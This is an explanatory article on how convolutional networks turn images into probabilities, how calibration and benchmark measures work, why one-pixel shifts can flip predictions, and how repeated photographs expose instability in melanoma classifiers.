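# Sensitivity of prediction probabilities in convolutional networks and the benchmark testing of medical AI

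## How a network's probability becomes a test result

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a program that learns from labelled examples to classify images. CNNs have dominated computer vision since 2012, and medical researchers have trained them to screen retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease, classify skin lesions and find metastases in lymph nodes. For each image, the network outputs a score between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the disease is present. Developers and regulators compare these systems on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of images with known diagnoses, and summarize each system's performance in a few figures.

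Two photographs of the same lesion, taken a minute apart with the camera moved slightly to the left, should receive the same score, but often they don't. The change in score between two images that should score alike is an output shift, and an output shift that crosses the line between "positive" and "negative" is a class flip. To measure either one, a tester needs at least two versions of an image. Lemay, Hoebel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Improving the repeatability of deep learning models with Monte Carlo dropout* that few public datasets contain several images of the same body part from one visit, and that developers rarely assess repeatability.

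### From pixels to a score

A computer stores an image as a grid of numbers, typically brightness values from 0 to 255. *Convolutional neural networks* (Yamashita, Nishio and colleagues, 2018), an introduction for radiologists, describes how a network processes this grid. The first layer slides a small block of weights, often 3 by 3, across the image. At each position it multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the products. A block with negative weights on the left and positive weights on the right gives a large sum at a vertical edge between dark and bright, and zero where the brightness is uniform. The sums form a new grid called a feature map. The layer applies many different blocks, and each produces its own map.

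The network then sets the negative values to zero, shrinks the maps (commonly by keeping the largest value in each 2-by-2 patch) and applies further blocks of weights to what remains. Later layers respond to more complex patterns over larger parts of the image. The last layer combines all these responses into a weighted sum. For a yes-or-no diagnosis the sum is one number, the logit z, which can take any value, negative or positive. A fixed formula, the sigmoid, squeezes it into a score:

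p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.50. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p), where p is the score, so adding 1 to the logit always multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The score changes much less when it starts near 0 or 1 than when it starts near 0.50. Adding 1 to the logit raises a score of 0.50 to 0.73, but raises 0.98 only to 0.993. The slope of the score with respect to the logit is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a score of 0.50 and about 0.02 at 0.98.

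The same disturbance inside the network can therefore shift one patient's score by 23 percentage points and another's by about one. Scores near 0 or 1 can barely change even when their logits change considerably. A jump from 0.02 to 0.98 requires a logit change of almost 8, far more than a borderline case needs to change its classification.

A network in use normally gives the same score every time it processes the same file. Some networks contain dropout, a procedure that randomly removes units during training, but developers usually switch it off before use. Changes in the score come from differences between the images or in preprocessing, the steps that turn the stored file into the network's input.

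### Order, threshold and value

A benchmark can use the order of the scores, whether each score falls above or below a threshold, or the actual values. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, review 32 performance measures and calculate all of them on one real example, the ADNEX model, which estimates before surgery whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. ADNEX is a clinical prediction model, not a CNN, but the arithmetic is the same for any system that outputs a probability. The test data cover 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour.

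The standard measure of how well a model ranks cases is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random diseased case scores higher than a random healthy one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means the model cannot separate the groups, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. ADNEX reached 0.91. Van Calster and colleagues imagine dividing all its probabilities by 100. No woman would then have an estimated risk above 1%, and surgeons who followed the model would treat every tumour as benign. The AUROC would still be 0.91, because the women would be ranked in the same order.

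Turning a probability into a decision requires a decision threshold, the score above which a case counts as positive. For ADNEX a common recommendation is 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each woman who needs one. At that threshold the model flagged 414 of the 434 malignant tumours, a diagnostic sensitivity of 95%, and correctly classified 296 of the 460 benign ones as negative, a specificity of 64%. Accuracy, the share of all cases classified correctly, was 79%. These measures ignore how far a score is from the threshold, so 0.11 and 0.99 both count as positive. An output shift affects them only if it moves a case across the threshold, which is a class flip. The measures also depend on the threshold chosen, and a value that suits one mammography machine may be wrong after a change of equipment or software.

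Scores are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that 80% of cases scored 0.8 have the disease. ADNEX was somewhat miscalibrated despite its good AUROC, since 23% more women had cancer than the sum of its probabilities implied. Miscalibration also affects decisions, because the reasoning behind a 10% threshold (nine unnecessary operations per necessary one) holds only if a score of 10% corresponds to a 10% risk.

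Van Calster and colleagues distinguish several grades of calibration. The definition above is "moderate" calibration, the usual target in benchmarks. "Strong" calibration would require the probabilities to be right for every combination of patient characteristics, which they consider practically unachievable. Moderate calibration describes groups of cases with similar scores and does not constrain the score that a second image of the same patient would receive.

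### Two ways to put a number on it

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the model's score and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for disease and 0 for health, so lower is better. Take four patients with scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, of whom only the first is ill. The squared differences are 0.01, 0.36, 0.09 and 0.04, and their average is 0.125. A useless model that gives every patient the prevalence as their score gets a Brier score of 0.25 when half the patients are ill and 0.09 when one in ten is, so Brier scores from populations with different prevalence are not directly comparable.

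Many medical imaging papers use the Brier score to measure calibration, but the score also depends on how well a model distinguishes ill patients from healthy ones. Lemay and colleagues correctly write that a value of 0 indicates perfect calibration, but a perfectly calibrated model can have a higher score. The useless model just described is perfectly calibrated, since half of the patients given a probability of 0.5 are ill, and its Brier score is 0.25.

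Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration alone. The tester sorts the cases into groups by score, finds the gap between the average score and the observed frequency of illness in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose 60 cases have an average score of 0.90 and 48 of them (80%) are ill, while 40 cases have an average score of 0.20 and 10 of them (25%) are ill. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, and the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

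Grouping cases into bins is the weak point of ECE. Cases with quite different scores can share a bin, where errors in opposite directions cancel, so ECE tends to understate miscalibration. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) reports the Brier score alongside ECE for this reason. Researchers also choose different numbers of bins and rules for setting their edges, so an ECE of 0.03 in one paper may not be comparable to 0.03 in another.

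Most machine-learning papers calculate ECE on the network's confidence in whichever class it predicts, which can miss errors in the probability of disease, the figure a clinician cares about. Suppose a network gives one group of patients a score of 0.8 and an equally large group a score of 0.2, and 70% of the first group and 10% of the second are ill. The network overstates the risk by 10 percentage points in both groups. But its confidence in the predicted class is 80% in both, and its predictions are correct for 70% of the first group and 90% of the second. If both groups fall into one bin, the average accuracy is 80%, which matches the confidence, so the ECE is zero. For a two-class diagnosis, it is safer to report ECE calculated on the probability of disease.

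### Temperature scaling

The usual fix for miscalibrated scores is temperature scaling. After training, the developer divides every logit by one positive constant T, the temperature, and changes nothing else in the network. A temperature above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5. With T = 2, a score of 0.98 becomes 0.875, a score of 0.90 becomes 0.75, and a score of 0.50 stays the same. A temperature below 1 pushes scores away from 0.5.

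To find T, the developer needs held-out data, which are labelled cases not used in training. The best temperature minimises the cross-entropy on these cases, which is the average of −log(probability assigned to the true diagnosis). Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, show that this is an easy problem with a single solution, provided the network misclassifies at least one held-out case. If it makes no mistakes there, which can happen by luck with a small medical dataset, minimising the cross-entropy drives the temperature towards zero and makes the scores more extreme, pushing each one towards 0 or 1. Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding temperatures below 1 to prevent this.

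In a two-class problem, temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive constant, which does not change their order. The sigmoid also preserves this order because it always turns a larger logit into a larger score, so the AUROC stays the same. Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 is also unchanged, because each logit keeps its sign.

In medicine, temperature scaling can change decisions made at a fixed threshold other than 50%. At a temperature of T = 2, a score of 0.05 becomes 0.19, which moves a patient from below a 10% threshold to above it. If the new scores are better calibrated, this change is a correction and the threshold should stay at 10%. With three or more diagnoses, only the order of the diagnoses within each image is guaranteed to stay the same, so the ranking of patients by their probability of a given diagnosis can change. For example, if one patient has probabilities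 of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20 and another has 0.58, 0.42 and almost zero, their probabilities for the first diagnosis become 0.46 and 0.54 at T = 2, and the second patient then ranks above the first.

A single temperature leaves a probability of 0.5 unchanged, so it also cannot correct a model that overstates the risk for everyone. Correcting this overstatement requires an added constant as well as a multiplier, a method known as Platt scaling.

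The temperature also changes the apparent size of output shifts. If two images of the same lesion score 0.9 and 0.5, the difference is 0.4, but scaling with T = 2 reduces it to 0.25. The network still responds to the images in the same way, and any class flips at the 0.5 threshold remain.

### Are current networks overconfident?

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) popularized temperature scaling. Guo and colleagues knew of no earlier use of it for calibration, though Mattei and Loureiro trace the idea to a statistical test that David Cox proposed in 1958. Guo and colleagues measured the CNNs of the time on standard photograph collections and found most of them overconfident, meaning that their average confidence was higher than their accuracy. A single well-chosen temperature reduced the ECE of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs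 in 100 classes, from 16.53% to 1.26%.

Their explanation is that training minimises cross-entropy, and once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can lower the cross-entropy further only by moving its scores closer to 0 and 1. In one training run, the error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the cross-entropy on those images got worse, so accuracy improved but the probabilities became less reliable. Deeper and wider networks had higher ECE, though the paper does not claim a cause. Lemay and colleagues connect the training objective to stability, arguing that because training discourages scores near 0.5, two images of the same borderline case tend to get widely separated scores on opposite sides of 0.5.

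The claim that modern networks are overconfident, still common in papers, is out of date as a general statement about image classifiers. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) compared 180 models and found that several recent families were both accurate and well calibrated. The best were non-convolutional models, including vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches.

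*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found underconfidence in newer models. ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, was right 86.2% of the time on ImageNet, the standard collection of web photographs, but it was underconfident, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.016.

In the medical half of the same study, Hekler and colleagues adapted four networks to breast ultrasound, skin lesions, retinal scans and children's chest X-rays. The two convolutional networks were better calibrated than the two transformers on all four datasets, the reverse of what Minderer and colleagues had found on photographs. Temperature scaling and a close variant were the most reliable ways to improve calibration, but they clearly helped only on the skin images. On severely altered photographs, recalibration sometimes made calibration worse,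 a problem similar to the trouble melanoma classifiers have with new data.

*Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) cites an earlier study by the same group on cervical cell samples, in which temperature scaling cut expected calibration error (ECE) by 85 to 95% for every architecture without affecting discrimination.

*Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification* (2026) compares two ways of dividing brain scans into training and test sets. When no patient appeared in both sets, a ResNet50, a common CNN, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.0321. Dividing the scans by image, which lets slices from one patient appear in both sets, lowered the ECE to 0.0034. Nearly all of the apparent miscalibration disappeared because the test had become easier. A very low ECE is therefore a reason to ask how the developers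 split the data.

General-purpose vision-language models answer written questions about an image. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) finds that every such model it tested was overconfident on three sets of medical questions, and that larger models were no less overconfident than smaller ones. By contrast, developers of CNNs that read medical images cannot safely assume either overconfidence or underconfidence. They have to measure calibration on the kind of images the system will receive, and can often improve it with little effort.

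### Two models with identical results

Even if that work is complete and calibration is perfect, two models can differ in ways that calibration does not show. In an invented example, two models score a test set of skin lesions, half of them malignant. Model A gives an image of a malignant lesion a score of 0.8 with probability 0.8, and a score of 0.2 otherwise. It gives an image of a benign lesion a score of 0.2 with probability 0.8, and a score of 0.8 otherwise. The model draws a new score for every image, so two photographs of the same lesion can get different scores. A real network is deterministic, but the random draw represents small differences between photographs that happen to affect its output. Model B produces scores in the same proportions but always gives the same lesion the same score.

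Given 500 malignant and 500 benign lesions, each model should score about 400 of the malignant lesions and 100 of the benign ones at 0.8. Of the lesions scored 0.8, 80% are malignant, as are 20% of those scored 0.2, so both models are perfectly calibrated. The AUROC is the probability that a random malignant lesion scores higher than a random benign one, with ties counted as half. The malignant lesion scores higher in 64% of pairs and ties in 32%, so the AUROC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80.

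| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic sensitivity and specificity, threshold 0.5 | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Two images of one lesion receive different diagnoses | 32% | 0% |

Models A and B differ only in the last row, which a test with one image per lesion cannot measure. Each lesion contributes one score and one diagnosis, and these pairs follow the same distribution under both models, so no statistic calculated from them can distinguish A from B, however many lesions the test includes. Temperature scaling would not change either model, since the best temperature is already 1.

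Even if all 1,000 lesions were photographed again, the changes in Model A's answers would show only in a lesion-by-lesion comparison. The model's total would be about 800 correct on both days, but it would misclassify about 160 lesions that it had classified correctly the first time, and correctly classify another 160 that it had gotten wrong.

With Model A, whether a patient is advised to have a biopsy can depend on which of two equally good photographs the nurse uploads. Model B gives the same advice for either photograph, but that advice is wrong for one patient in five.

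Model A could still be the better choice for a clinic that combines several images. Its errors are independent from one photograph to the next, so a second photograph adds information, whereas with B it adds nothing. If both images score 0.8 with A, the probability of malignancy rises to 94%. If they disagree, the probability is 50%, and the doctor knows that the diagnosis is uncertain. A clinic that takes only one image gets the same accuracy from either model, but A's diagnosis might change if the photograph were retaken.

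Real networks fall between the two, with some errors that recur on every image of a lesion and others that appear on only some. Where a given network falls has to be measured, and the AUROC, accuracy and calibration from a single-image test do not show it.

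## One-pixel shifts and why convolution does not keep outputs stable

Moving an image by one pixel is about the smallest change a tester can make, and for decades engineers expected it not to affect a convolutional network's output. Kunihiko Fukushima, whose neocognitron of the early 1980s inspired modern CNNs, argued that when every layer is convolutional, the final response does not depend on where a pattern appears. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, tested this claim on six widely used networks. In the worst of their tests, a one-pixel change altered the predicted class of nearly 30% of images.

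### Six networks and 1,000 photographs

Azulay and Weiss (journal version 2019) drew 1,000 random photographs from ImageNet. They took trained VGG16, ResNet50 and InceptionResNetV2 networks from the Keras software library, and trained VGG16, ResNet50 and DenseNet121 networks from PyTorch. They then made two nearly identical versions of each photograph, using four procedures.

The crop procedure cut a random square from the photograph, resized it to fit the network's input (typically 224 by 224 pixels), and repeated this with the square moved one pixel diagonally. The black-background procedure shrank the photograph until its shorter side measured 100 pixels, placed it at a random position on a black square, and then moved it by one pixel. A third procedure filled the background with colours averaged from the photograph. The fourth kept the position fixed and enlarged the picture by a single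 pixel, for example from 100 to 101. A person cannot see the difference between the two versions in any pair.

For each pair, they recorded whether the network's top class changed, which is the many-class counterpart of a class flip. They also measured the output shift as the absolute change in the probability of the class that ranked first in the original version. Temperature scaling would change the size of the shifts but not the number of top-class changes.

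| Network | Top class changes, crop | Top class changes, black background | Mean change in probability, crop | Mean change in probability, black background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (PyTorch) | 6.2% | 18% | 0.038 | 0.060 |
| ResNet50 (PyTorch) | 6.1% | 20% | 0.040 | 0.086 |
| DenseNet121 (PyTorch) | 6.8% | 19% | 0.045 | 0.079 |
| VGG16 (Keras) | 5% | 11% | 0.027 | 0.030 |
| ResNet50 (Keras) | 14% | 29% | 0.058 | 0.093 |

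The Keras version of ResNet50 changed its answer more than twice as often under cropping as the PyTorch version, so the rate depends on more than the architecture. These percentages don't carry over directly to diagnosis. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, many of them similar breeds of dog, so a small disturbance can easily swap two close candidates. Azulay and Weiss reported the change in probability partly to rule out such swaps as the explanation, and an average change of about 3 to 9 percentage points is too large to come from near-ties alone.

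They also acknowledge that the networks' training images did not include small pictures surrounded by black, so the high rates in that test partly reflect unfamiliar input. In response, they distinguish full from partial invariance. A fully invariant system gives the same output for any pattern and its shifted copy, whereas a partially invariant one does so only for patterns similar to its training images. The black-background results rule out full invariance. The crop results are the better guide to a network in ordinary use, since developers use the same kind of cropping in training.

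### How subsampling loses a pattern

A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position. If the image moves one pixel to the right, the feature map does too, apart from some changes at the edges. Summing or averaging all the values in the map then gives a number that does not depend on position. ResNet50 and InceptionResNetV2 end with such an average, called global average pooling, so their scores would stay the same, apart from edge effects, if every earlier layer shifted its output in this way.

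CNNs shrink their feature maps to save computation, usually by keeping only every second position (called subsampling, or a stride of 2). Suppose a block of weights responds to some small detail with a 1 at position 4 and a 0 everywhere else. A layer that keeps positions 0, 2, 4 and 6 retains the 1, and the sum of the map is 1. If the image shifts by one pixel, the response moves to position 5, which the layer discards. The sum is now 0, and later layers receive no information about the detail.

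Blurring the map before subsampling prevents this. The blur replaces each value with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour, so the single 1 becomes 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 at positions 3, 4 and 5. The layer keeps only the 1/2 at position 4, so the sum is 1/2. After the shift, the three values are at positions 4, 5 and 6, and the layer keeps the two quarters, which also sum to 1/2.

A deep network subsamples several times, and the factors multiply. After five layers with a stride of 2, the network keeps one position in 32 along each axis. Its output is then guaranteed to stay the same only if the image moves by a multiple of 32 pixels horizontally and vertically, which is true of one shift in 1,024. Azulay and Weiss put the factor for InceptionResNetV2 at 60, so the guarantee covers one shift in 3,600.

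Measurements inside networks fit this explanation. In *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, Zhang (2019) compared the feature maps of a VGG network before and after every possible shift of a small image. Up to the first subsampling step, the maps moved exactly with the image. After that step, they did so only when the shift was a multiple of two pixels, and each further subsampling step doubled that multiple. Azulay and Weiss trained simple classifiers on the outputs of intermediate layers. A one-pixel shift changed fewer than 5% of the predictions made from early layers, and the rate rose with depth.

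Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, found the same periodic pattern in the accuracy of a simple network that reads handwritten digits. With pooling windows 2, 3 or 4 pixels wide, accuracy peaked whenever the shift was a multiple of the window's width and fell in between. VGG16 is also sensitive to shifts because its last layers give each position in the feature map its own weight. One variant replaced these layers with global average pooling, and another added such averages at several depths. Over shifts of up to 50 pixels, the average loss of accuracy compared with a centred image fell from 9 percentage points to 6 in the first variant and 5 in the second. The remaining loss still showed traces of the pooling grid. ResNet50 was designed with global average pooling and is still unstable, so that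 change cannot fully solve the problem.

### The condition for a stable sum

According to the Nyquist-Shannon sampling theorem, a signal must be sampled at a rate of at least twice its highest frequency, or subsampling can damage it. A layer that keeps every second position can therefore preserve only patterns that repeat every four pixels or more slowly. Finer patterns appear in the samples as coarser ones that were not in the original feature map, an effect called aliasing.

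Azulay and Weiss apply to CNNs an idea that Simoncelli and colleagues introduced in 1992. A feature map r(x) is "shiftable" if the kept samples are enough to reconstruct its value at every position x:

r(x) = Σᵢ B(x − xᵢ) r(xᵢ)

Here the xᵢ are the positions the layer keeps, and B is a fixed interpolation curve that spreads each sample over its surroundings. By the sampling theorem, the map is shiftable exactly when its frequencies stay within the limit.

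The proof that global pooling is then stable takes one line. Sum both sides over all positions x:

Σₓ r(x) = Σᵢ r(xᵢ) Σₓ B(x − xᵢ) = K Σᵢ r(xᵢ)

The inner sum over B is the same number K for every sample, because moving a curve does not change its total. The left side is the sum over the complete map, which does not change when the image shifts. So the sum over the kept samples, which are all the network has, does not change either, though individual samples can still rise and fall. Azulay and Weiss extend the result to transformations that move different parts of an image by different amounts, provided each detail moves together with its surroundings.

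Shiftability is sufficient for a stable sum but not necessary. The blur with weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 lets through some frequencies above the limit. It still gave equal sums in the example because it completely removes the pattern that alternates at every pixel, which is the only fine pattern that can distort the sum at a stride of 2.

### Why training on shifted images is not enough

Developers routinely use data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the images, including random crops. A network therefore receives the same photograph at many slightly different positions, and could in principle learn smooth features that survive subsampling. However, the training objective only measures how well the network answers on the training images and their altered copies, so a network can satisfy it without becoming stable on other images.

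This matters because photographers tend to frame their subjects in similar ways. Azulay and Weiss marked the eyes in ImageNet's pictures of Tibetan terriers and found that nearly all the pictures are centred close-ups of the face. A network can classify these pictures correctly at every offset and still be unstable when the dog is small and off to one side. When they varied the size of pictures embedded in a larger frame, a one-pixel change altered about 10% of predictions at a size near 220 pixels and, for the newer networks, about 30% at 100 pixels.

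That experiment involved an artificial background, so they ran a more direct test using only crops. For each of 1,000 images, they found the ten most similar training images by comparing the features ResNet50 computes just before its final layer. When an image had close matches in the training set, its top class almost never changed after a one-pixel shift. For images with poor matches, the rate of change approached 30%. All three networks showed the same pattern. A low average rate can therefore hide a group of unusual images with very unstable scores. If medical images behave the same way, rare presentations of a disease would be the ones at risk, and a benchmark of textbook cases would miss most of the instability.

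Augmentation helps mainly with changes like those used in training. Zhang trained a VGG network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and checked how often two random shifts of one image received the same label. The labels agreed 88.1% of the time when the network was trained without shifted images and 96.6% of the time when it was trained with them. Azulay and Weiss also trained networks on CIFAR-10 with different kinds of augmentation, and each network became more stable mainly for the sizes and placements used in its training. They found no sign that any network had learned invariance as a general rule.

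### Blurring inside the network

Anti-aliasing, a routine step in signal processing, removes fine detail before subsampling. CNN designers had largely dropped it because max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each patch, gave better accuracy than averaging. But max pooling is sensitive to small shifts. For example, applied to successive pairs, it turns the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 into 0, 1, 0, 1. If the row moves by one position, the result is 1, 1, 1, 1, and the sum rises from 2 to 4. Zhang showed how to combine max pooling with anti-aliasing.

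Zhang observed that max pooling first takes the maximum at every position, which does no harm, and then discards every other result. Inserting a blur between these two steps gives 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 for the original row and 0.75 four times for the shifted row, so both outputs sum to 3.

On ImageNet, three blurs of increasing strength raised how often ResNet50 classified two shifted versions of an image the same way by 0.8, 1.7 and 2.1 percentage points. Doubling the number of layers raised it by only 0.6 points. Blurring also improved accuracy by 0.7 to 0.9 points, although it discards information, and made predictions somewhat more stable under other changes. In short clips where noise, blur, brightness or rotation varied slightly from frame to frame, the top class changed between frames 6.9% of the time, down from 7.9%.

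Azulay and Weiss ran their own tests on Zhang's networks and found the benefit relatively small. With small embedded pictures, a one-pixel shift still changed the top class about 15% of the time, and the rate reached 20% for unusual images under cropping. They attribute the remaining instability to the step that sets negative values to zero. In a linear system, one good blur would be enough, because later linear steps cannot bring back frequencies that the blur has removed. But zeroing part of a signal creates sharp edges, which contain high frequencies.

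Their example starts with a single 1 and a blur with weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1. Keeping every second value gives 0, 4, 4, 0 for one position of the image and 1, 6, 1, 0 after a one-pixel shift. Both rows sum to 8, so the blur has kept the total stable. Setting every value below 5 to zero then leaves only zeros in the first row and a single 6 in the second, so the sums become 0 and 6. This step is a simplified version of what a network does when it subtracts a constant and discards negative results. Whether the sums diverge in a real network depends on the weights it has learned, so no blur chosen in advance can guarantee stability.

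A CNN that never subsamples is guaranteed to keep its output stable when the image shifts. Azulay and Weiss trained one on CIFAR-10, and it was perfectly stable and about as accurate as the ordinary version, at roughly 80%. On larger images, such a network requires too much computation. Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, kept subsampling but used the strongest responses to choose which positions the layer keeps, so that the sampling grid moves with the image. This gives perfect stability without blurring if the shifts are circular, meaning that pixels pushed out on one side re-enter on the other.

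Cameras do not produce circular shifts. When a camera turns slightly, part of the scene leaves the picture and something new enters at the opposite edge. In *Making Vision Transformers Truly Shift-Equivariant*, Rojas-Gomez and colleagues (2023) applied adaptive sampling to transformers, but the 100% guarantee no longer held when they tested ordinary shifts, because the content at the borders changes. Readers who see a claim of perfect shift invariance should therefore always check which shifts were tested.

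### Chance shifts and worst-case shifts

A tester can choose a perturbation before looking at the network's answers, or search for one that makes the network fail. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines an adversarial example as a natural-looking input that someone has made by slightly altering a real one to make a model give the wrong output. Such an input shows what can happen in the worst case, but not how often a model fails by accident. Azulay and Weiss applied the same kind of one-pixel change to every image without searching for failures, so their percentages are average rates.

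Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, measured consistency and adversarial robustness for the same shifts. Consistency is the probability that a random shift within a given limit leaves the prediction unchanged. Adversarial robustness is the share of images whose prediction stays the same under every shift within that limit, so it cannot exceed consistency. For ResNet50 with a limit of one pixel, a random shift changed the top class 5.5% of the time, but 13.6% of images had at least one shift that changed it.

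Both rates would be useful in a clinic even if nobody were trying to fool the system. The average rate estimates how likely a result is to change when a nurse retakes a photograph. The worst-case rate is the share of patients whose result depends on positioning at all, including those whose first photograph gave the right answer. The worst-case rate also rises as the tester allows more shifts, so it is hard to interpret unless the tester states the limit.

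### Newer convolutional networks and transformers

Shifman and Weiss tested networks from 2015 to 2023 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They resized each photograph to 256 by 256 pixels, cut out a square of 224 by 224, and moved the square. They used only photographs where the object stayed in view throughout, to avoid counting cases in which the shift removed it. The table gives the percentage of top-class changes, calculated from their results.

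| Network | Random shift, up to 1 pixel | Worst shift, up to 1 pixel | Random shift, up to 9 pixels | Worst shift, up to 9 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 5.5% | 13.6% | 8.4% | 30.2% |
| ConvNeXt, small version | 3.9% | 10.2% | 7.2% | 24.8% |
| ConvNeXt, large version | 2.1% | 5.7% | 3.7% | 14.4% |
| OpenCLIP | 5.6% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 34.8% |
| DINOv2 | 2.4% | 6.6% | 4.1% | 15.8% |
| AFC | 1.0% | 2.7% | 3.4% | 12.3% |

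The ResNet50 figure of 5.5% is close to the 6.1% that Azulay and Weiss found with crops. The rate was less than half as high for the large ConvNeXt and for DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels on a very large image collection. Scale alone does not explain this, since OpenCLIP learned from 2 billion pairs of images and texts and did no better than ResNet50. However, Shifman and Weiss evaluated OpenCLIP's accuracy with a different type of classifier. The 2019 figures for crops are too high for the best recent networks. Shifman and Weiss did not repeat the black-background test, so their study has no recent figures to compare with the earlier rates of 11 to 29%.

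Their abstract reports the more alarming result that a one-pixel shift significantly changes the representation of about 40% of images in state-of-the-art models. They used each network's internal features to find the most similar picture among 1,300 of the same class, and checked whether any one-pixel shift changed the match. The 40% is therefore a worst-case figure, and it does not count changes in the predicted class. A developer who builds a medical classifier on such features still has reason to test the finished classifier.

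Transformers have their own source of instability. They first cut the image into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, which is equivalent to a convolution with a stride of 16. A one-pixel shift moves a column of pixels from each patch into the next, so the content of every patch changes. Many also give each patch a fixed code that marks its position in the image.

Studies disagree about whether CNNs are more robust to shifts than transformers. *Demystify Transformers & Convolutions in Modern Image Deep Networks* (2022) shifted images by up to 64 pixels and found that convolution-based designs kept the same predicted label more often than a design in which every patch interacts with every other. *Improved Robustness of Vision Transformer via PreLayerNorm in Patch Embedding* (2021) concluded that transformers are about as robust to shifts as CNNs, but it measured accuracy and shifted images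 by at most 16 pixels.

Accuracy can stay level while many individual predictions change, as with Model A and its two photographs of each lesion. *Fine-grained Recognition in the Noisy Wild* (Rodner, Simon and colleagues, 2016) reports the same effect in networks that identify bird species. Mirroring the pictures changed 14% of the labels from AlexNet, an early CNN, but its accuracy stayed at 62.56%. For VGG19, 10% of the labels changed and accuracy fell by 0.14 percentage points. The 2021 result is therefore weak evidence that transformers give stable answers for individual images.

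Some recent designs handle the nonlinear steps that Zhang's blur could not. They enlarge the feature map before each such step, so that it can represent the new high frequencies, and filter these out before shrinking the map again. AFC in the table is a CNN of this type. It is perfectly stable under circular shifts. Under realistic shifts it was the most stable of the six, but its predictions still changed.

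Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, did the same for a transformer. Under random circular shifts, the original kept its top class 91.4% of the time and the redesigned version 99.5%. Their accuracy was almost the same, at 82.0% and 81.8%. Half-pixel shifts gave nearly identical results, whereas a version with adaptive sampling fell from 100% to 94.0%. The redesigned transformer was also more robust than four others under realistic shifts, but training time rose from 69 to 487 hours on the same eight graphics processors.

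Shifman and Weiss propose a remedy that needs no retraining. A fixed formula rates every possible smaller crop of the image, and the network receives only the highest-rated crop. If the camera moves by a pixel, that crop is usually still in the picture, so the network gets exactly the same pixels as before. The formula doesn't have to find the object, and even a random one works as long as it always gives the same crop the same rating. For images 256 pixels wide and crops of 150, they prove that at least 93% of predictions stay the same under every one-pixel shift, for any network. With DINOv2 and a random formula, the worst-case rate of top-class changes fell from 6.6% to 1.3%, while accuracy dropped from 84.1% to 82.7%.

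The method handles only shifts by whole pixels, and its guarantee weakens as the shifts get larger. Two photographs of a mole taken a minute apart also differ in angle, distance and light. Zhang found that anti-aliasing helped a little with such changes in everyday photographs, and it is one of the remedies researchers have tried on skin images.

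## Melanoma classifiers shown the same lesion several times

A doctor can photograph a mole five times in a minute without harming the patient, so skin lesions are convenient for testing whether a network gives the same answer each time. Dermatologists examine suspicious lesions through a dermatoscope, a magnifier that shows colours and structures below the surface of the skin. If they cannot rule out melanoma, the skin cancer that kills the most people, they take a biopsy and a pathologist examines the tissue. Most research networks have the narrower task of separating melanomas from nevi, the benign moles that melanomas can resemble.

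Studies comparing such networks with doctors have often used a single photograph of each lesion. Haggenmüller (2023), in *The Skin Classification Project*, reviews 19 of these studies and finds that 18 took place in highly experimental settings, where doctors usually entered their diagnoses in an online form. In the one study where clinicians recorded their diagnoses while examining the patient, dermatologists significantly outperformed the network.

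### Repeated photographs from a teledermatology service

In *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence*, Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021) trained variants of ResNet50 to tell melanomas from nevi. Their main system averaged the scores of five such networks, and on three benchmarks it separated the two diagnoses about as well as dermatologists did. One benchmark consisted of 101 lesions from the teledermatology service of a veterans' hospital in San Francisco, where clinics send photographs to a dermatologist elsewhere. Fourteen dermatologists judged which of these lesions might need a biopsy. Young and colleagues then set the decision threshold at a score of 0.209, where the system's diagnostic sensitivity matched that of the dermatologists.

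For 79 of the lesions, the hospital had several photographs from the same visit. For 24 of these lesions (30%), some photographs scored above the threshold and others below it, so the advice depended on which photograph the system received. The estimate is rough because there were so few lesions (95% confidence interval about 21% to 41%).

Part of this disagreement may come from real differences between the photographs. Clinics usually photograph a lesion from several angles and magnifications, with and without a dermatoscope, and one view can show a feature that another does not. Young and colleagues show pairs that look almost the same but received different diagnoses, though the 30% figure is not limited to such pairs.

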